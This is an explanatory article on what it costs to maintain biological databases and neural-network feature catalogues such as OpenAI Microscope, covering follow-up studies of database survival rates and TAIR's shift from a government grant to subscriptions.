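# Maintaining, funding and discontinuing research catalogues: biological databases and catalogues of neural network features

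## What a research catalogue is and what keeping one alive involves

A research catalogue is an online collection of entries describing objects of research, such as genes, proteins or parts of a neural network, that other researchers look up and cite. Biologists have run such catalogues for more than thirty years. Catalogues of neural networks came later, and OpenAI released one of them, OpenAI Microscope, in April 2020. Every catalogue costs money each year, even when nobody adds to it, and the money often comes from a grant that lasts only a few years or from a company that can lose interest.

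### A gene page and a neuron page

FlyBase is a model organism database, a curated database on one much-studied species, the fruit fly. FlyBase's *Gene* (2026) page for *eyeless*, in the release of 18 June 2026, begins with a one-sentence summary: the gene encodes a protein that controls other genes, takes part in eye development and contributes to forming the brain. The page then lists 21 terms for the biological processes in which the gene takes part, 18 of them based on experiments, followed by 52 variants of the gene and 107 stocks of flies. A note records that flies grow extra eyes on their wings, legs and antennae when researchers switch the gene on there. The references date from 1922 to 2026. The curators' work was to find the results of other people's experiments, check them and collect them under one identifier.

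The neuron page describes unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. OpenAI used this unit as its example when it launched Microscope. A researcher might claim that 4c:447 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). With a linkable page for each unit, anyone can look at all three and judge the claim. According to Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020), the pages showed an artificial image optimized to activate the unit, the pieces of training photographs that activate it most, and plots of its response to test patterns. A computer can generate such a page from the network, the photographs and some code, so no curator has to read a paper to make one.

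So the two catalogues age differently. The gene page will stay incomplete for as long as people publish on *eyeless*. InceptionV1's training is over, so a correct description of what activates unit 447 could stay correct for decades, but only for readers who know exactly which network it came from. OpenAI's launch post mentions five versions of InceptionV1 in circulation, and a reader who picks the wrong one will find a different unit at number 447.

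### The terms from interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple, numbered elements called neurons, or units. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. That result is the neuron's activation for a given input. In training, a computer adjusts the weights over many examples until the network does its task well. A feature is a pattern, such as a wheel or a curve, that the network represents in a single neuron or across many.

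Feature visualization generates an image that activates a chosen neuron. *Feature Visualization* describes the procedure, which starts from random noise and repeatedly uses derivatives to find and make small changes to the image that raise the neuron's activation. The resulting image is a hypothesis about what the neuron responds to, so catalogues usually show real photographs next to it.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns, which makes a catalogue page for a single neuron hard to read. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, applies a common remedy, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to the same vision network. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to split the first network's activations into many features, with only a few active at once. A catalogue of SAE features therefore depends on two trained networks.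 If the SAE's weights are lost, nobody can test its features on new inputs, even with the original network.

### What upkeep consists of

Hosting means keeping the files and website reachable, which requires storage, a server and a domain name that someone renews. It is needed every year, even if the catalogue doesn't change, and the amount needed grows with the volume of data.

Software also needs repeated repair, because browsers, programming libraries and security threats change even when the site does not. The cost depends heavily on the system. *A unified platform to manage, share, and archive morphological and functional data* describes a shared database for insect neuroscience whose founders put maintenance at a small fraction of the development cost and expected their existing agreement with the web developers to cover them for at least five more years. *The Undiagnosed Diseases Program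 Integrated Collaboration System (UDPICS)* describes a clinical research system whose yearly upkeep exceeded its one-time development cost of about $400,000. Each year it needed $250,000 for local support staff, $150,000 for infrastructure, $100,000 for software licences, $50,000 for vendor support and $2,000 for security monitoring, a total of $552,000. A private system for patient data, with commercial licences and some curation included in the staff budget, is a poor guide to what a public website costs, but it suggests caution about any general claim that upkeep is cheap after development.

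Curation is expert work that adds, checks and corrects entries. Wood, Jeffryes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Empowering biological knowledgebases* that curators of a biological catalogue read the full text of a paper, identify the genes or proteins in it, and link each to a fact, a type of evidence and a source. They estimate that roughly 100 to 200 professionals worldwide do this full-time for literature-based catalogues. Nearly all of the cost is wages. Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018) report in *Funding knowledgebases* that UniProt, a large catalogue of proteins, had an income of about $17 million a year and spent over 90% of it on salaries. Its curators read or evaluated 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year and fully curated about 8,000.

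Whether curation is expensive depends on the comparison. Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated that curation for the EcoCyc database cost $219 per article over five years, or 0.088% of the estimated cost of the research behind each article. But *ESF Workshop on ‘Sustainability and Governance of Web and GRID Resources’* reports participants' view that curated databases cost vastly more than repositories, which mainly store what others deposit.

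Volunteers can do part of the work. FlyBase needed short gene summaries for a species with almost 14,000 protein-coding genes. Its staff wrote a program to find the researchers who had worked most on each gene, then e-mailed them to ask for drafts. They received 1,800 submissions within three months (Antonazzo, Urbano and colleagues, 2020, *Building a pipeline to solicit expert knowledge from the community*). Paid curators still had to edit the drafts for consistency, and the pipeline took work to build and run.

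User support is easy to overlook, but questions continue for as long as people use a catalogue, even after its last new entry. *FlyBase* (Gramates, Agapite and colleagues, 2022) describes help pages for almost every part of the FlyBase site and a help address where staff generally answer within three days. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) reports that curators at The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR), the equivalent database for a small plant that geneticists study, answer dozens of questions a month and prepare data sets on request.

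Some interpretability catalogues have the further cost of running the model on request. OpenAI avoided this with Microscope by computing the images in advance. According to OpenAI's post, visualizing networks systematically can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors, but this is a one-time expense, and any web server can deliver the resulting image files. A catalogue that lets visitors enter their own sentence or photograph and see which features respond needs a trained network kept ready on suitable hardware, so its running costs rise with every visit, even if the entries never change.

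Curation is the only item on this list that a team can stop without any visible effect the next day, so it is probably the easiest to cut. Reiser and colleagues write that databases that lose funding cut back on work such as curation, become static, or shut down.

### Four states of a catalogue

Four terms cover most of what happens to catalogues when money runs short, and they are more precise than "dead" and "alive". The examples here are invented.

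- *Maintained*: reachable, and someone still updates or repairs it. Two curators run a catalogue of moss genes and publish a corrected edition every three months.
- *Frozen*: reachable but no longer updated (some studies call this "archived"). A doctoral student's catalogue of neurons in an image network still opens, and its last change dates from the week she graduated.
- *Withdrawn*: no longer reachable at its published address. The domain name of a catalogue of beetle proteins has lapsed, and the links in forty papers lead to an error message.
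- *Restricted*: still running, but open only to subscribers, partners or another limited group. A company keeps a catalogue of its language model's features for its own staff and two partner universities.

One catalogue can be in several of these states at once. Suppose the founder of the beetle catalogue had put a copy of the data in a public repository before the domain lapsed. The website would be withdrawn, but the data files would be frozen and anyone could download them. The loss would matter mainly to people who relied on the site's search tool, since the protein sequences would still be available. TRANSFAC, a catalogue of the proteins that regulate genes, was both frozen and maintained when Gabella and colleagues described it. Its free version dated from 2005, while its owners regularly updated a professional version for subscribers.

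Individual entries can also lag behind the catalogue that contains them. The March and June 2026 editions of FlyBase's *Gene* (2026) page on *eyeless* have the same summary, with the same review date, 7 March 2019. FlyBase was still issuing releases, but nobody had necessarily looked at the summary in seven years, and it may not have needed changing.

### Why grants and users both fall short

Most biological catalogues have lived on research grants, which the people who run them consistently say are a poor fit. Grants are competitive and reward innovation, so a catalogue has to compete with new projects, many of which, Gabella and colleagues point out, could not go ahead without it. Staff add features to make the catalogue look innovative, and each new feature makes it more expensive to maintain. Funding comes in rounds of three to five years, and funders judge applications by criteria they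 wrote for research projects. Reiser and colleagues add that even a temporary gap between grants can drive out experienced staff, and that established tools often serve users better than novel ones, which is hard to argue in a research grant application.

Gabella and colleagues work at an institute that co-runs UniProt, and Reiser and colleagues ran TAIR, so both groups have an interest in how catalogues are funded. Their argument is still strong, because users need a catalogue indefinitely and anyone can see from the grant terms that its funder commits for five years at most. Fixed-term grants do have advantages. A new catalogue often begins as a by-product of a research project, and a grant is a sensible way to find out whether anyone wants it. Regular review also stops a funder from paying forever for a site that people no longer use. The problem arises when a catalogue has proved useful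 but its staff must still argue that it is new to get funding.

Users have little individual reason to start paying for a free catalogue at that point, because it is a public good. One person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and people who don't pay get the same access as those who do.

UniProt's figures show how strong the effect is. Gabella and colleagues estimated 83,000 unique users a month and rounded the yearly cost up to €20 million, or about €241 per user. Wood and colleagues cite a later estimate that each user gains up to €5,475 a year from UniProt. On these figures, nearly everyone would come out ahead if all users paid an equal share. But a user who thinks only of her own benefit gains by paying €241 only if it raises the chance that UniProt survives the year by at least 4.4 percentage points (241 divided by 5,475). Her share is one 83,000th of the budget, so it probably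 raises that chance by closer to a thousandth of a percentage point. She does better to keep the money and hope that others pay, and so does everyone else. The inputs are rough, and monthly visitors are not the same as yearly users, but the gap is so wide that better numbers would hardly close it.

TAIR's experience fits this reasoning. After TAIR tried voluntary sponsorship by companies, Reiser and colleagues concluded that voluntary funding always lags behind a mandatory requirement and amounts to "rewarding free riders and penalizing good citizens". Countries can free-ride too. Gabella and colleagues note that researchers all over the world use the Swiss-curated part of UniProt, but only Swiss and US funds pay for the work done on it in Switzerland.

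*Data issues in the life sciences* observes that projects and the institutions that host them have little incentive to preserve data for the long term, since they bear the cost. *Motivating data contributions via a distinct career currency* treats open data as a public good and argues that if researchers get too little in return for sharing it, they may put less effort into collecting good data in the first place.

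The argument has limits. People do donate, some out of loyalty and some because a colleague asked. A single large user, such as a drug company, may gain enough from a catalogue to fund much of it alone. A catalogue is also a public good only while its owners keep it free. They can solve the funding problem by adding a login page that restricts access to people who pay.

### What kinds of evidence exist

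Follow-up counts, in which researchers take an old list of databases and check which ones still work, are the most systematic evidence on how long catalogues last. Gabella and colleagues cite a count of 153 databases, and Reiser and colleagues cite one of 326 databases listed in 1997. These counts give a rate of loss but weaker evidence about its causes, and their results depend on what the researchers accept as working.

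Case histories describe the causes in detail, but they usually cover large, well-loved databases whose staff had the time and motive to write them. Small catalogues that vanished quietly rarely have one. Funding studies compare ways of paying and estimate their costs, though many of the estimates are rough. Gabella and colleagues warn readers not to treat theirs as financial reference data.

The remaining evidence is the dated releases, data files, code and third-party copies that catalogues leave behind. It can be thin, and it is easy to read too much into it. *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, for instance, is a third party's page for one neuron in the first layer of InceptionV1, designed to show an optimized image and the ten photographs that activate the neuron most. It is evidence that people outside OpenAI can build a catalogue of this type, but not that Microscope's own pages and files are still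 reachable. One can check that only by trying their addresses.

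## How long biological databases last: follow-up studies

Follow-up counts of how many biological databases still work vary widely, mainly because researchers started from different kinds of list and defined "working" differently.

### 326 databases over 18 years

Starting from DBcat, a catalogue of biological databases, Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015) followed 326 databases from 1997 to 2015 in *Longevity of biological databases*. According to Reed, Denise and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond blast*, a database counted as dead if its server did not respond, or if its search or another major function had stopped working. This is broader than "withdrawn", since a site with a broken search box may still let visitors browse or download the entries. Over 60% of the databases were dead and a further 14% were "archived", or frozen, leaving at most about 85 still maintained.

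Most of the surviving databases were important to the main work of the institution that housed them, and had core support from it. Attwood and colleagues therefore warn researchers and funders to consider the risks before creating databases outside such institutions. That seems sensible, but some of the causation could run the other way, because an institution is more likely to adopt a database, and to call it central to its work, once the database has many users. Institutional support isn't assigned at random, so a follow-up count can't show how much it helped databases survive.

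Converting a loss over 18 years to a yearly rate makes it easier to compare with losses over five or ten years. If exactly 60% of the databases died, and each had the same chance of dying every year, then the share *s* that survives a single year satisfies *s*^18 = 0.4. This makes *s* about 0.95 and the yearly loss about 5%. The half-life, the time until half the databases are gone, is 18 × ln 0.5 / ln 0.4, or about 13.6 years. If frozen databases also count as lost, the total loss is 74%, which gives a yearly loss of about 7% and a half-life of 9.3 years. The real share of dead databases was a little over 60%, so the true figures are slightly worse.

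The constant rate is an assumption that a total for 18 years can't confirm. Suppose instead that half of the databases were fragile and 20% of those disappeared each year, while the other half were well supported and only 1.4% disappeared each year. About 40% of the whole list would still be alive after 18 years, the same as at a constant 5%. But almost 11% would disappear in the first year and under 2% of those remaining in the eighteenth, and half the list would be gone in a little over nine years. Forecasts for old databases would differ even more. Of the databases that reach 18 years, only 40% would last another 18 at a constant 5%, compared with about 76% in the mixed population, where almost all the fragile ones would already be gone. The 5% is an average over a list, so a funder would be wrong to read it as the risk to any particular database.

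The average also does not show bad years, such as one in which a grant programme closes and several databases end together. The databases on the 1997 list were presumably of different ages. Any that started and failed before 1997 were probably never on it, so the count may miss some of the earliest failures.

### Imker's census of 1,727 databases

The journal *Nucleic Acids Research* publishes a yearly issue of articles about databases, which gives a larger sample with a date for each entry. In *25 Years of Molecular Biology Databases*, Imker (2018) reviewed 3,055 of these articles from 1991 to 2016 and identified 1,727 different databases, checking names, web addresses and authors to avoid counting a renamed database twice. Between December 2016 and February 2017, Imker tried the published addresses of the 1,714 that had been available on the web. A database counted as available if at least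 one address led to the database itself. Some addresses led instead to a closure notice, a university's home page or an online shop, all of which a program that only checks whether a page loads would have counted as available.

The journal introduced about 104 new databases a year from 2002 to 2016. Availability fell by 3.8% a year for databases that first appeared between 2001 and 2016. Imker contrasts this with a 2014 study of data behind published articles, in which positive replies to data requests fell by 17% a year.

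Imker's 3.8% roughly agrees with the 5% from the 1997 list once both are put on the same scale. Imker describes a straight-line decline across databases of different ages, so the 3.8% is best read as percentage points, meaning that for each extra year of age, about four fewer databases in every hundred still worked. If nearly all the newest databases worked, this decline would leave about 43% working after 15 years. A constant yearly loss of about 5.5%, close to the 5% from the 1997 list, would leave the same share.

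The share of databases still working stops declining steadily with age among those that first appeared between 1991 and 2001. An average of 39.5% of these still worked, 105 in all. Imker offers two explanations. The research community may be able to keep a growing number of databases alive long term, even though many new ones fail. Or it may be able to support only about 100 established databases, so that old ones must end as newer ones take their place. One round of tests can't show which is right. A mixture of fragile and robust databases would produce the same levelling-off without any limit on capacity, and that seems the simpler explanation.

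Whichever is right, new databases are launched faster than old ones disappear. With 104 launches and a constant 5% loss each year, the number of working databases would grow until it reached about 2,080 (104 divided by 0.05), when losses would match launches. The true number of launches is higher, since many databases never appear in this journal. Imker concludes that the community is much better able to start databases than to sustain them.

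### Whether citations predict survival and upkeep

Database staff often include citation counts in funding applications, so it matters whether citations are related to a database's survival. Imker ranked the articles in each yearly issue by citations, averaged the ranks for each database and sorted the databases into four bands. She excluded articles published after 2012 because they had had too little time to collect citations. In the top band, 80% of the databases still worked, compared with 61% in the third band and 44% in the bottom one.

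As a sign of upkeep, Imker also looked for a dated update or release on the sites of the 816 databases in this group that were still available, and found one for 434 of them (53%). Dates were almost twice as common in the top citation band as in the bottom one. The most common period for the last update was also the most recent, 2016 to 2017, although in the bottom band this could easily have been chance. Imker's conclusion that most of the databases still available are actively maintained is too optimistic. It fits the sites that show a date, but the other 47% probably include many that nobody has updated for years.

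*Towards a catalogue of biodiversity databases* gives some idea of how many reachable databases are frozen in another field. It started from an index of 600 databases, of which 266 were both accessible and relevant to the survey. Only 139 of those were up to date in 2017, so roughly half were frozen or at least behind. In the 1997 sample, about a third of the reachable databases (14 out of 40) were frozen.

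Databases with more citations tend to survive, but survival could also produce citations, because a closed database stops attracting users and so probably citations. *On the lifetime of bioinformatics web services* (Kern, Fehlmann and Keller, 2020) reports the same pattern in online analysis tools and also leaves the direction of cause open. Among tools published from 2010 to 2012, those the study could reach at least once had about five times as many citations on average as those it never reached. Only four of the unreachable tools had more than 100 citations, but 70 of the working ones had fewer than ten. Heavily cited tools therefore rarely vanished, but a low count was weak evidence that a tool would. Some of the little-cited survivors may be cheap to run, or have one person who cares about them.

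Imker found that a database's citations in its first few years don't predict whether it will last. Imker also cites a survey of more than 200 database providers, in which over 90% had less than three years of secured funding. Many providers therefore have to ask for more money before their citation counts are informative.

### Counts since 2020

Among the newer counts, Kern and colleagues' is the best test of whether a site works, because they checked each site repeatedly. They collected 2,396 web tools published since 2010 and had a program download each tool's main page every day for 133 days, starting on 13 April 2020. About 90% of the tools from 2019 and 2020 were reachable, but only about 50% of those from 2010, which gives a half-life of roughly ten years. Most of the tools analyse a user's data and only some are databases, so the half-life applies only loosely to catalogues. It also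 overstates how long tools keep working, because a tool counted as reachable if its main page opened, even if its analysis didn't run.

A researcher who visits each site only once will record some temporary faults as permanent closures. In the daily visits, the median outage lasted one day. On an average day 74% of the tools worked, while 79% worked on at least one day of the period, so the error in this sample is only about five percentage points.

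Some of the longer outages were reversible. Kern and colleagues picked 47 tools from 2019 and 2020 that had not worked at all in the first two weeks, and e-mailed the scientists responsible. More than half replied, nearly all of them on the same day. Fourteen tools were back within a day, and about half came back eventually. It seems that in many cases the fault had gone unnoticed or had not been thought urgent before the e-mail.

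Friedrichs and Königs (2023), in *A web-based platform for the annotation and analysis of NAR-published databases*, manually checked 2,025 distinct databases in the online collection that accompanies the *Nucleic Acids Research* issues and found about 75% still available. They remark that this differs significantly from the result for the 1997 list. The makeup of the collection probably explains much of the gap. It mixes old databases with recent ones, and Imker notes that its editors remove defunct databases every year. Removing them raises the share that a survey finds available.

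Database Commons, a larger directory, has the same problem and also lists some dead databases as alive. Reed and colleagues report that in November 2023 it marked 5,213 of its 6,380 databases (82%) as alive. But Friedrichs and Königs found that the directory's automatic check is often wrong, because an address that now leads to an unrelated or malicious site still returns a success code.

In *Disappearing repositories*, Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023) found a far lower rate of closure. Of the research data repositories listed in re3data, a registry covering all disciplines, 191 (6.2%) had shut down by January 2023. This is a share of all repositories ever registered, including those that had only just opened, so it can't be compared with a loss over 18 years. The repositories that closed had a median age of 12 years at closure, but most repositories were still open, so this isn't a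 typical lifespan.

The lowest survival rates come from the most recent count. In *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology’s digital databases*, Dowding, Dunne and colleagues (2026) searched for openly accessible databases in palaeontology and the Earth sciences and analysed 118 researcher-run ones. They report that nearly half became inactive within five years, fewer than 15% survived ten years and 5% stayed active for more than 15 years.

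The abstract gives a milder figure, that about 85% of the databases last less than 15 years, which doesn't match the 5% in the main text. Thirty of the databases had the same start and end year, so the duration statistics rest on the other 88. Dowding and colleagues also dated the end of a database mainly by its last update or latest publication. Many of the "extinct" databases may therefore still be online, and would then count as frozen. Dowding's team includes people who run such databases and are arguing for more funding, but their data are public, and nothing suggests that they picked cases to suit the argument.

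### The counts on one scale

The last column converts each study's own result with the constant-rate formula so that the studies can be compared. All the weaknesses described above still apply.

| Count | Sample | What counted as lost | Share lost | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwood and colleagues | Databases listed in 1997 | Dead | Over 60% in 18 years | About 5% |
| Attwood and colleagues | The same | Dead or frozen | About 74% in 18 years | About 7% |
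| Imker | Databases first described 1991–2001 | No published address leads to the database | About 60% in 15 to 25 years | About 4% to 6% |
| Kern and colleagues | Web tools published in 2010 | Main page does not open | About 50% in 10 years | About 7% |
| Dowding and colleagues | Researcher-run palaeontology and Earth science databases | No recorded activity | Nearly 50% in 5 years | About 13% |

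Researchers who tested whether database websites still worked found yearly losses of about 4% to 7%, across three samples and three decades. Those who checked whether anyone still maintained the databases found higher losses. A team planning a catalogue should probably expect maintenance to end well before the website stops working.

The samples differ in ways that bias the survival figures in opposite directions. *Nucleic Acids Research* selects databases that are already well developed, and its editors have threatened to refuse new database articles from senior authors who neglect their old databases. Both should make Imker's databases last longer than average. Many had also existed for years before their first article, so they had survived the early period in which weak projects fail. Dowding and colleagues excluded databases affiliated with government bodies, including state-funded museums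 and geological surveys. If institutional support helps survival, as the 1997 sample suggests, this removed some of the databases most likely to survive.

None of these studies separates the effect of a database's age from the effect of the period in which it ran. The first web databases in Imker's census date from 1994, so a database on the 1997 list had been on the web for a few years at most. Its staff had to cope with changes in technology that a team starting in 2015 did not face. Later databases have had to deal with more frequent software updates and more attacks. To find out whether the risk at a given age has risen or fallen, researchers would have to test the same lists repeatedly, but so far they have mostly drawn up new ones.

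### Reasons, moves and real losses

Databases that show the same error message can have gone offline for very different reasons. *Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions*, a survey of databases on how proteins bind other molecules, mentions lost funding, the departure of the person who ran the website, and a decision to close a database that another had made redundant. Dowding and colleagues describe a cyberattack on Berlin's natural history museum that cut off access to a database of marine microfossils, which a single expert maintained with intermittent funding. Copies stored elsewhere are helping to restore it.

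Dowding and colleagues found that the rate at which their databases became inactive peaks at 5, 15 and 25 years, which they connect with five-year grants. This is plausible, given how most databases are funded. But researchers tend to publish while a grant is running, so if a database's end date is taken from its latest article, the database can seem to end with its grant even when the site stays online. Asking the staff, or matching each database to the dates of its grants, would provide better evidence.

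Testing whether a published address still works also misses many moves. Kern and colleagues found 185 tools that had changed their address without announcing the new one in a paper, and excluded them from the main analysis. Someone who followed the published link would have thought these tools were gone. Strecker and colleagues checked current and archived versions of each closed repository's website and found that 44% had moved their data to another repository and 12% still offered limited access. They cite a much lower figure for the 1997 sample, in which 7% of databases had moved to new sites. Repositories may be easier to move because they mostly hold files that others deposited, whereas a curated catalogue also has links between entries, a search system and staff who know how the parts work together.

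Some databases close with little loss to science. In the survey of protein-binding databases, 26 of 79 had no working website or download. Some of the 26 had closed because an existing database covered the same material. In many other cases, the curated information was gone and would take time and money to recreate. It is also unclear how much was lost in Imker's top citation band, where a fifth of the databases no longer worked. Each may have moved without leaving a trace, may no longer have been useful, or may be a serious loss, and Imker recommends looking at them one by one.

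Counts can also err in the other direction, because they don't distinguish a database that almost closed from one that was never in danger. Strecker and colleagues describe three databases, including EcoCyc and OMIM (a catalogue of human genes and genetic disorders), whose users campaigned publicly to save them when funding was at risk. All three were still running in 2023. Checking whether a database's web address works also doesn't detect a change in who may use the database. KEGG, a database of genes and biochemical pathways, has the second-highest citation total in Imker's census, at 16,832, and is one of several heavily cited databases that have turned to subscriptions or donations. Scientists who can't pay may lose access to part of such a database even though its home page still opens.

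## TAIR: a database that replaced its grant with subscriptions

TAIR, the database on the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, went online in 1999 and its curators still add data every week, so a follow-up count would include it among the survivors. But it lost its main funder in 2013, and since 2014 academic researchers have needed a subscription for full access. TAIR's staff have published figures on the change several times, so the move from a grant to fees is unusually easy to follow.

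### How TAIR lost its grant

The plant biology department of the Carnegie Institution for Science ran TAIR for its first 14 years, and three successive grants from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid almost all the costs. Carnegie's announcement, *Leading plant database goes subscription* (2013), reported that about 60,000 scientists used TAIR, viewing more than a million pages a month.

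TAIR's funding trouble started when its NSF grant came up for renewal in 2009. Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions* preserves the letters TAIR's staff sent to users at the time. Many users had written to the NSF in support, but its policy barred the responsible officers from reading such letters until they had decided. The officers approved one more year of level funding, followed by three years at 75%, 50% and 25% of that amount. The grant had been worth $1.6 million a year, as Bob Grant reported in *Plant Data, for a Price*, so the last three years would have brought in roughly $1.2 million, $800,000 and $400,000.

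According to the staff's letter, the NSF had no way to fund the running costs of a long-term database, and it encouraged TAIR to seek other funding, including subscriptions. TAIR's director, Eva Huala, later said there was an unstated feeling at the NSF that this kind of curation was "too expensive, not scalable". She had just lost the grant, so NSF officials might have put it differently.

TAIR's staff first tried to avoid charging readers. In 2010 they signed up two companies, Dow AgroSciences and Syngenta, and a research institute as sponsors. They preferred sponsorship to charging companies because it let anyone explore the data without logging in. Meanwhile, Arabidopsis researchers planned a new portal, Araport, which opened in 2014 with money from the NSF and a British research council. Araport was meant to bring together data and tools that many groups would build and fund separately.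 However, *Araport*, the project's own description, places TAIR's main job, intensive human curation of gene function, outside the portal's funded mandate.

The grant ended on 31 August 2013, when TAIR had four staff left. They told users that they had strongly resisted subscriptions four years earlier but now saw no other sustainable way to keep the data current. The four staff founded Phoenix Bioinformatics, a nonprofit, which took on TAIR as its first project in September. Companies had to subscribe from October 2013 and academic researchers from 1 April 2014.

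### What subscribers pay

Phoenix considered charging researchers who submit data, as some repositories do. But TAIR's curators enter most of the data themselves, so there were too few submitters to charge, and the remaining option was to charge readers.

Academic publishers often set a university's price by its size and how much research it does. Reiser and colleagues looked at a year of TAIR's traffic and found that size predicted usage poorly. Florida State University, a large institution, used TAIR little, while the smaller Dartmouth College used it heavily. They therefore sorted 685 institutions into four tiers by number of visits. To set a price, they multiplied a subscriber's estimated share of all TAIR usage by the revenue TAIR needed, then gave larger subscribers a discount. If TAIR needed $860,000, for example, an institution with 0.5% of the usage would start at $4,300. Larger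 subscribers got discounts because one large contract takes less work to manage, and to encourage deals that cover students and poorer laboratories, who might never subscribe on their own.

Phoenix Bioinformatics' *TAIR Funding* sets out the current version. Phoenix counts the paid pages that people on an institution's network view between July and June, and the total decides the next year's tier:

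| Tier | Paid page views in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 or more |
| 2 | 5,000 to 9,999 |
| 3 | 1,000 to 4,999 |
| 4 | Fewer than 1,000 |

Institutions that subscribe together get 10% off. A government agency can buy access for every academic researcher in its country. Companies pay according to their annual revenue, regardless of how much they use the site.

Charging by use makes a library's bill harder to predict, and librarians complained about this early on. Phoenix responded by offering contracts that fix the price for several years, and 32 institutions had signed one by late 2015.

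Individuals used to buy unlimited access by the month or year. On 10 March 2025 Phoenix Bioinformatics replaced this with usage units, which its *Individual Subscription FAQ* explains. Opening a gene page uses one unit, and the reader can return to it free for 24 hours. Downloading a recent data file uses 25. Anyone who links an ORCID, a standard identifier for researchers, gets 50 free units a year. A further 300 units cost $500, or $200 for the first purchase in a 12-month period. Phoenix estimates that about 60% of individual users need no more than 350 units a year, so $200 should be enough for most of them. Still, charging by the page gives readers a reason not to open a gene page out of curiosity, which is an odd result for a team that once turned down fees to protect free exploration.

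### What people can see without paying

Someone who has used up the 50 free units can't open gene pages or use many of the tools, but can still download the older data as files. Phoenix publishes a new set for subscribers every three months and moves it to a public folder a year later, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the data with credit. A fact that a curator enters just after one release therefore takes about 15 months to become free. Zenodo, a general research repository, also has a copy of the public files, so part of TAIR would probably survive if its website closed.

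One important set of data, the labels describing what genes do, reaches the public sooner. TAIR's curators choose these labels from a shared vocabulary called the Gene Ontology, and Phoenix exports them every quarter to the consortium that runs the ontology, where other databases can get them. The delay mostly affects the remaining curated material, such as gene summaries and descriptions of mutant plants, and the convenience of seeing everything about a gene on one page.

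Teachers can ask for free access for a course. Access is also free on request for historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and institutions in countries covered by Research4Life, a programme that opens journals to poorer countries. Some of the people the exemption is for may miss out because they don't know to ask.

### The University of California's licence

UC Davis' *Purchase Agreement* (2014) sets out the terms of an early subscription, which covered nine University of California campuses from April 2014 to March 2017. The published copy has the fee blacked out, but the other terms are readable.

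Current staff and students could use TAIR, and so could members of the public using library computers. They could copy limited excerpts, publish them with credit and run text-mining programs on the database for research, but they couldn't copy large parts of it or pass it on. Phoenix promised reasonable efforts to keep the site running 98% of the time each month, which allows for about 14 hours of downtime. Either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice, and the university would then get back the fees for the unused period.

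When the contract ended, the university could ask for one copy of the entire database and either keep using it or have an outside archive store it, unless the university had broken the rules on copying. This clause also applied if Phoenix became insolvent, although someone would still have had to be there to hand over the files. Most research grants end without giving a database's users a comparable right.

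Phoenix Bioinformatics gave a smaller customer, the Institute of Experimental Botany in Prague, less favourable terms. Their contract, *TAIR Subscription Agreement For Non-Profit, Governmental, and Educational Entities* (2016), is in the Czech state's public register of contracts. The institute could keep material that its staff had already obtained, but it had no right to a full copy, no uptime target and no right to leave early with a refund. Perhaps the University of California's librarians negotiated harder, or Phoenix changed its standard contract between the two agreements. The Czech copy does include the price, a small expense for a working laboratory: $595 for 14 months, or about $510 a year for the whole institute, with 3% annual increases from the second renewal.

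### Results in the first two years

Within a year of the first fees, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 a year. Reiser and colleagues call TAIR self-sustaining at that level and say it kept up its rate of curation while making overdue repairs. The sum was close to TAIR's 1999 budget but only a little over half of the old $1.6 million grant. Fees didn't cover quite everything, as a separate grant from the Sloan Foundation paid for new subscription software, which Phoenix also wanted to offer to other databases. Four staff had remained in 2013, and nine people at Phoenix signed the 2016 article, though author lists are only a rough guide to how many people worked on TAIR.

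By October 2015 the subscribers were China, Switzerland, four consortia, 146 single institutions, ten companies and 240 individuals, and 98% of academic institutions had renewed. Of the 685 institutions in the earlier count, Phoenix had signed up 26 of the 57 heaviest users (46%) but only 46 of the 456 lightest (10%). Real coverage was better than this, since some universities had access through their country or a consortium. Still, a biologist who needs TAIR a few times a year is most likely to find that her library hasn't paid if she works at a light-use institution.

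Overall use hardly changed. Between 1 September and 7 November, visits fell 2.3%, from 401,471 in 2013 to 392,242 in 2015, while page views rose. The number of people who submitted data on gene function or activity also rose, from 97 in the year before academic fees to 123 in the following year.

These figures come from people whose salaries depend on the subscriptions, and the visit counts are a weak test of lost access even if they are accurate. TAIR's use had been climbing before 2013, so it might have grown without the fees. A person who leaves when asked to pay may also still count as a visit. Reiser and colleagues' count of network addresses is more revealing. Of the 12,691 addresses that reached TAIR in September 2015, 6,316 belonged to subscribing institutions, so about half had no institutional subscription. Some of that half belonged to people with personal subscriptions, and many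 of the rest may have needed only the few free pages then offered each month.

There is little independent evidence on this point. The Czech contract confirms that at least one institute paid a modest price, but contracts can't show who went without. *Arabidopsis bioinformatics resources* (Doherty, Friesner and colleagues, 2019), a community workshop report, counts more than 30,000 researchers who use Arabidopsis or data from it, but Huala and TAIR's current director, Tanya Berardini, helped write it. A useful test would compare how often scientists at subscribing and non-subscribing universities cited TAIR before and after 2014. Phoenix could also publish how many readers reach the free limit and never buy anything.

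### The break-even condition

A database funded by subscriptions needs *N* × *f* ≥ *C*, where *N* is the number of subscribers, *f* the average fee and *C* the yearly cost. That cost includes collecting the money, which requires contracts, invoices, login software and someone to talk to librarians.

TAIR's 402 subscribers in 2015 paid about $2,100 each on average, but the amount varied widely by type of subscriber. The average for each group, estimated from the revenue and the group's share of it, was roughly $116,000 per country, $14,000 per company, a little over $3,000 per institution or consortium, and $72 per individual. These estimates are approximate because the figures come from slightly different months. To raise $860,000 from individuals alone at $72 each, TAIR would have needed about 12,000 of them, 50 times as many as it had.

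Library budgets were therefore probably decisive. A library already has money set aside for subscriptions and staff who handle them, and one payment covers everyone on campus, so individual biologists have little chance to free-ride.

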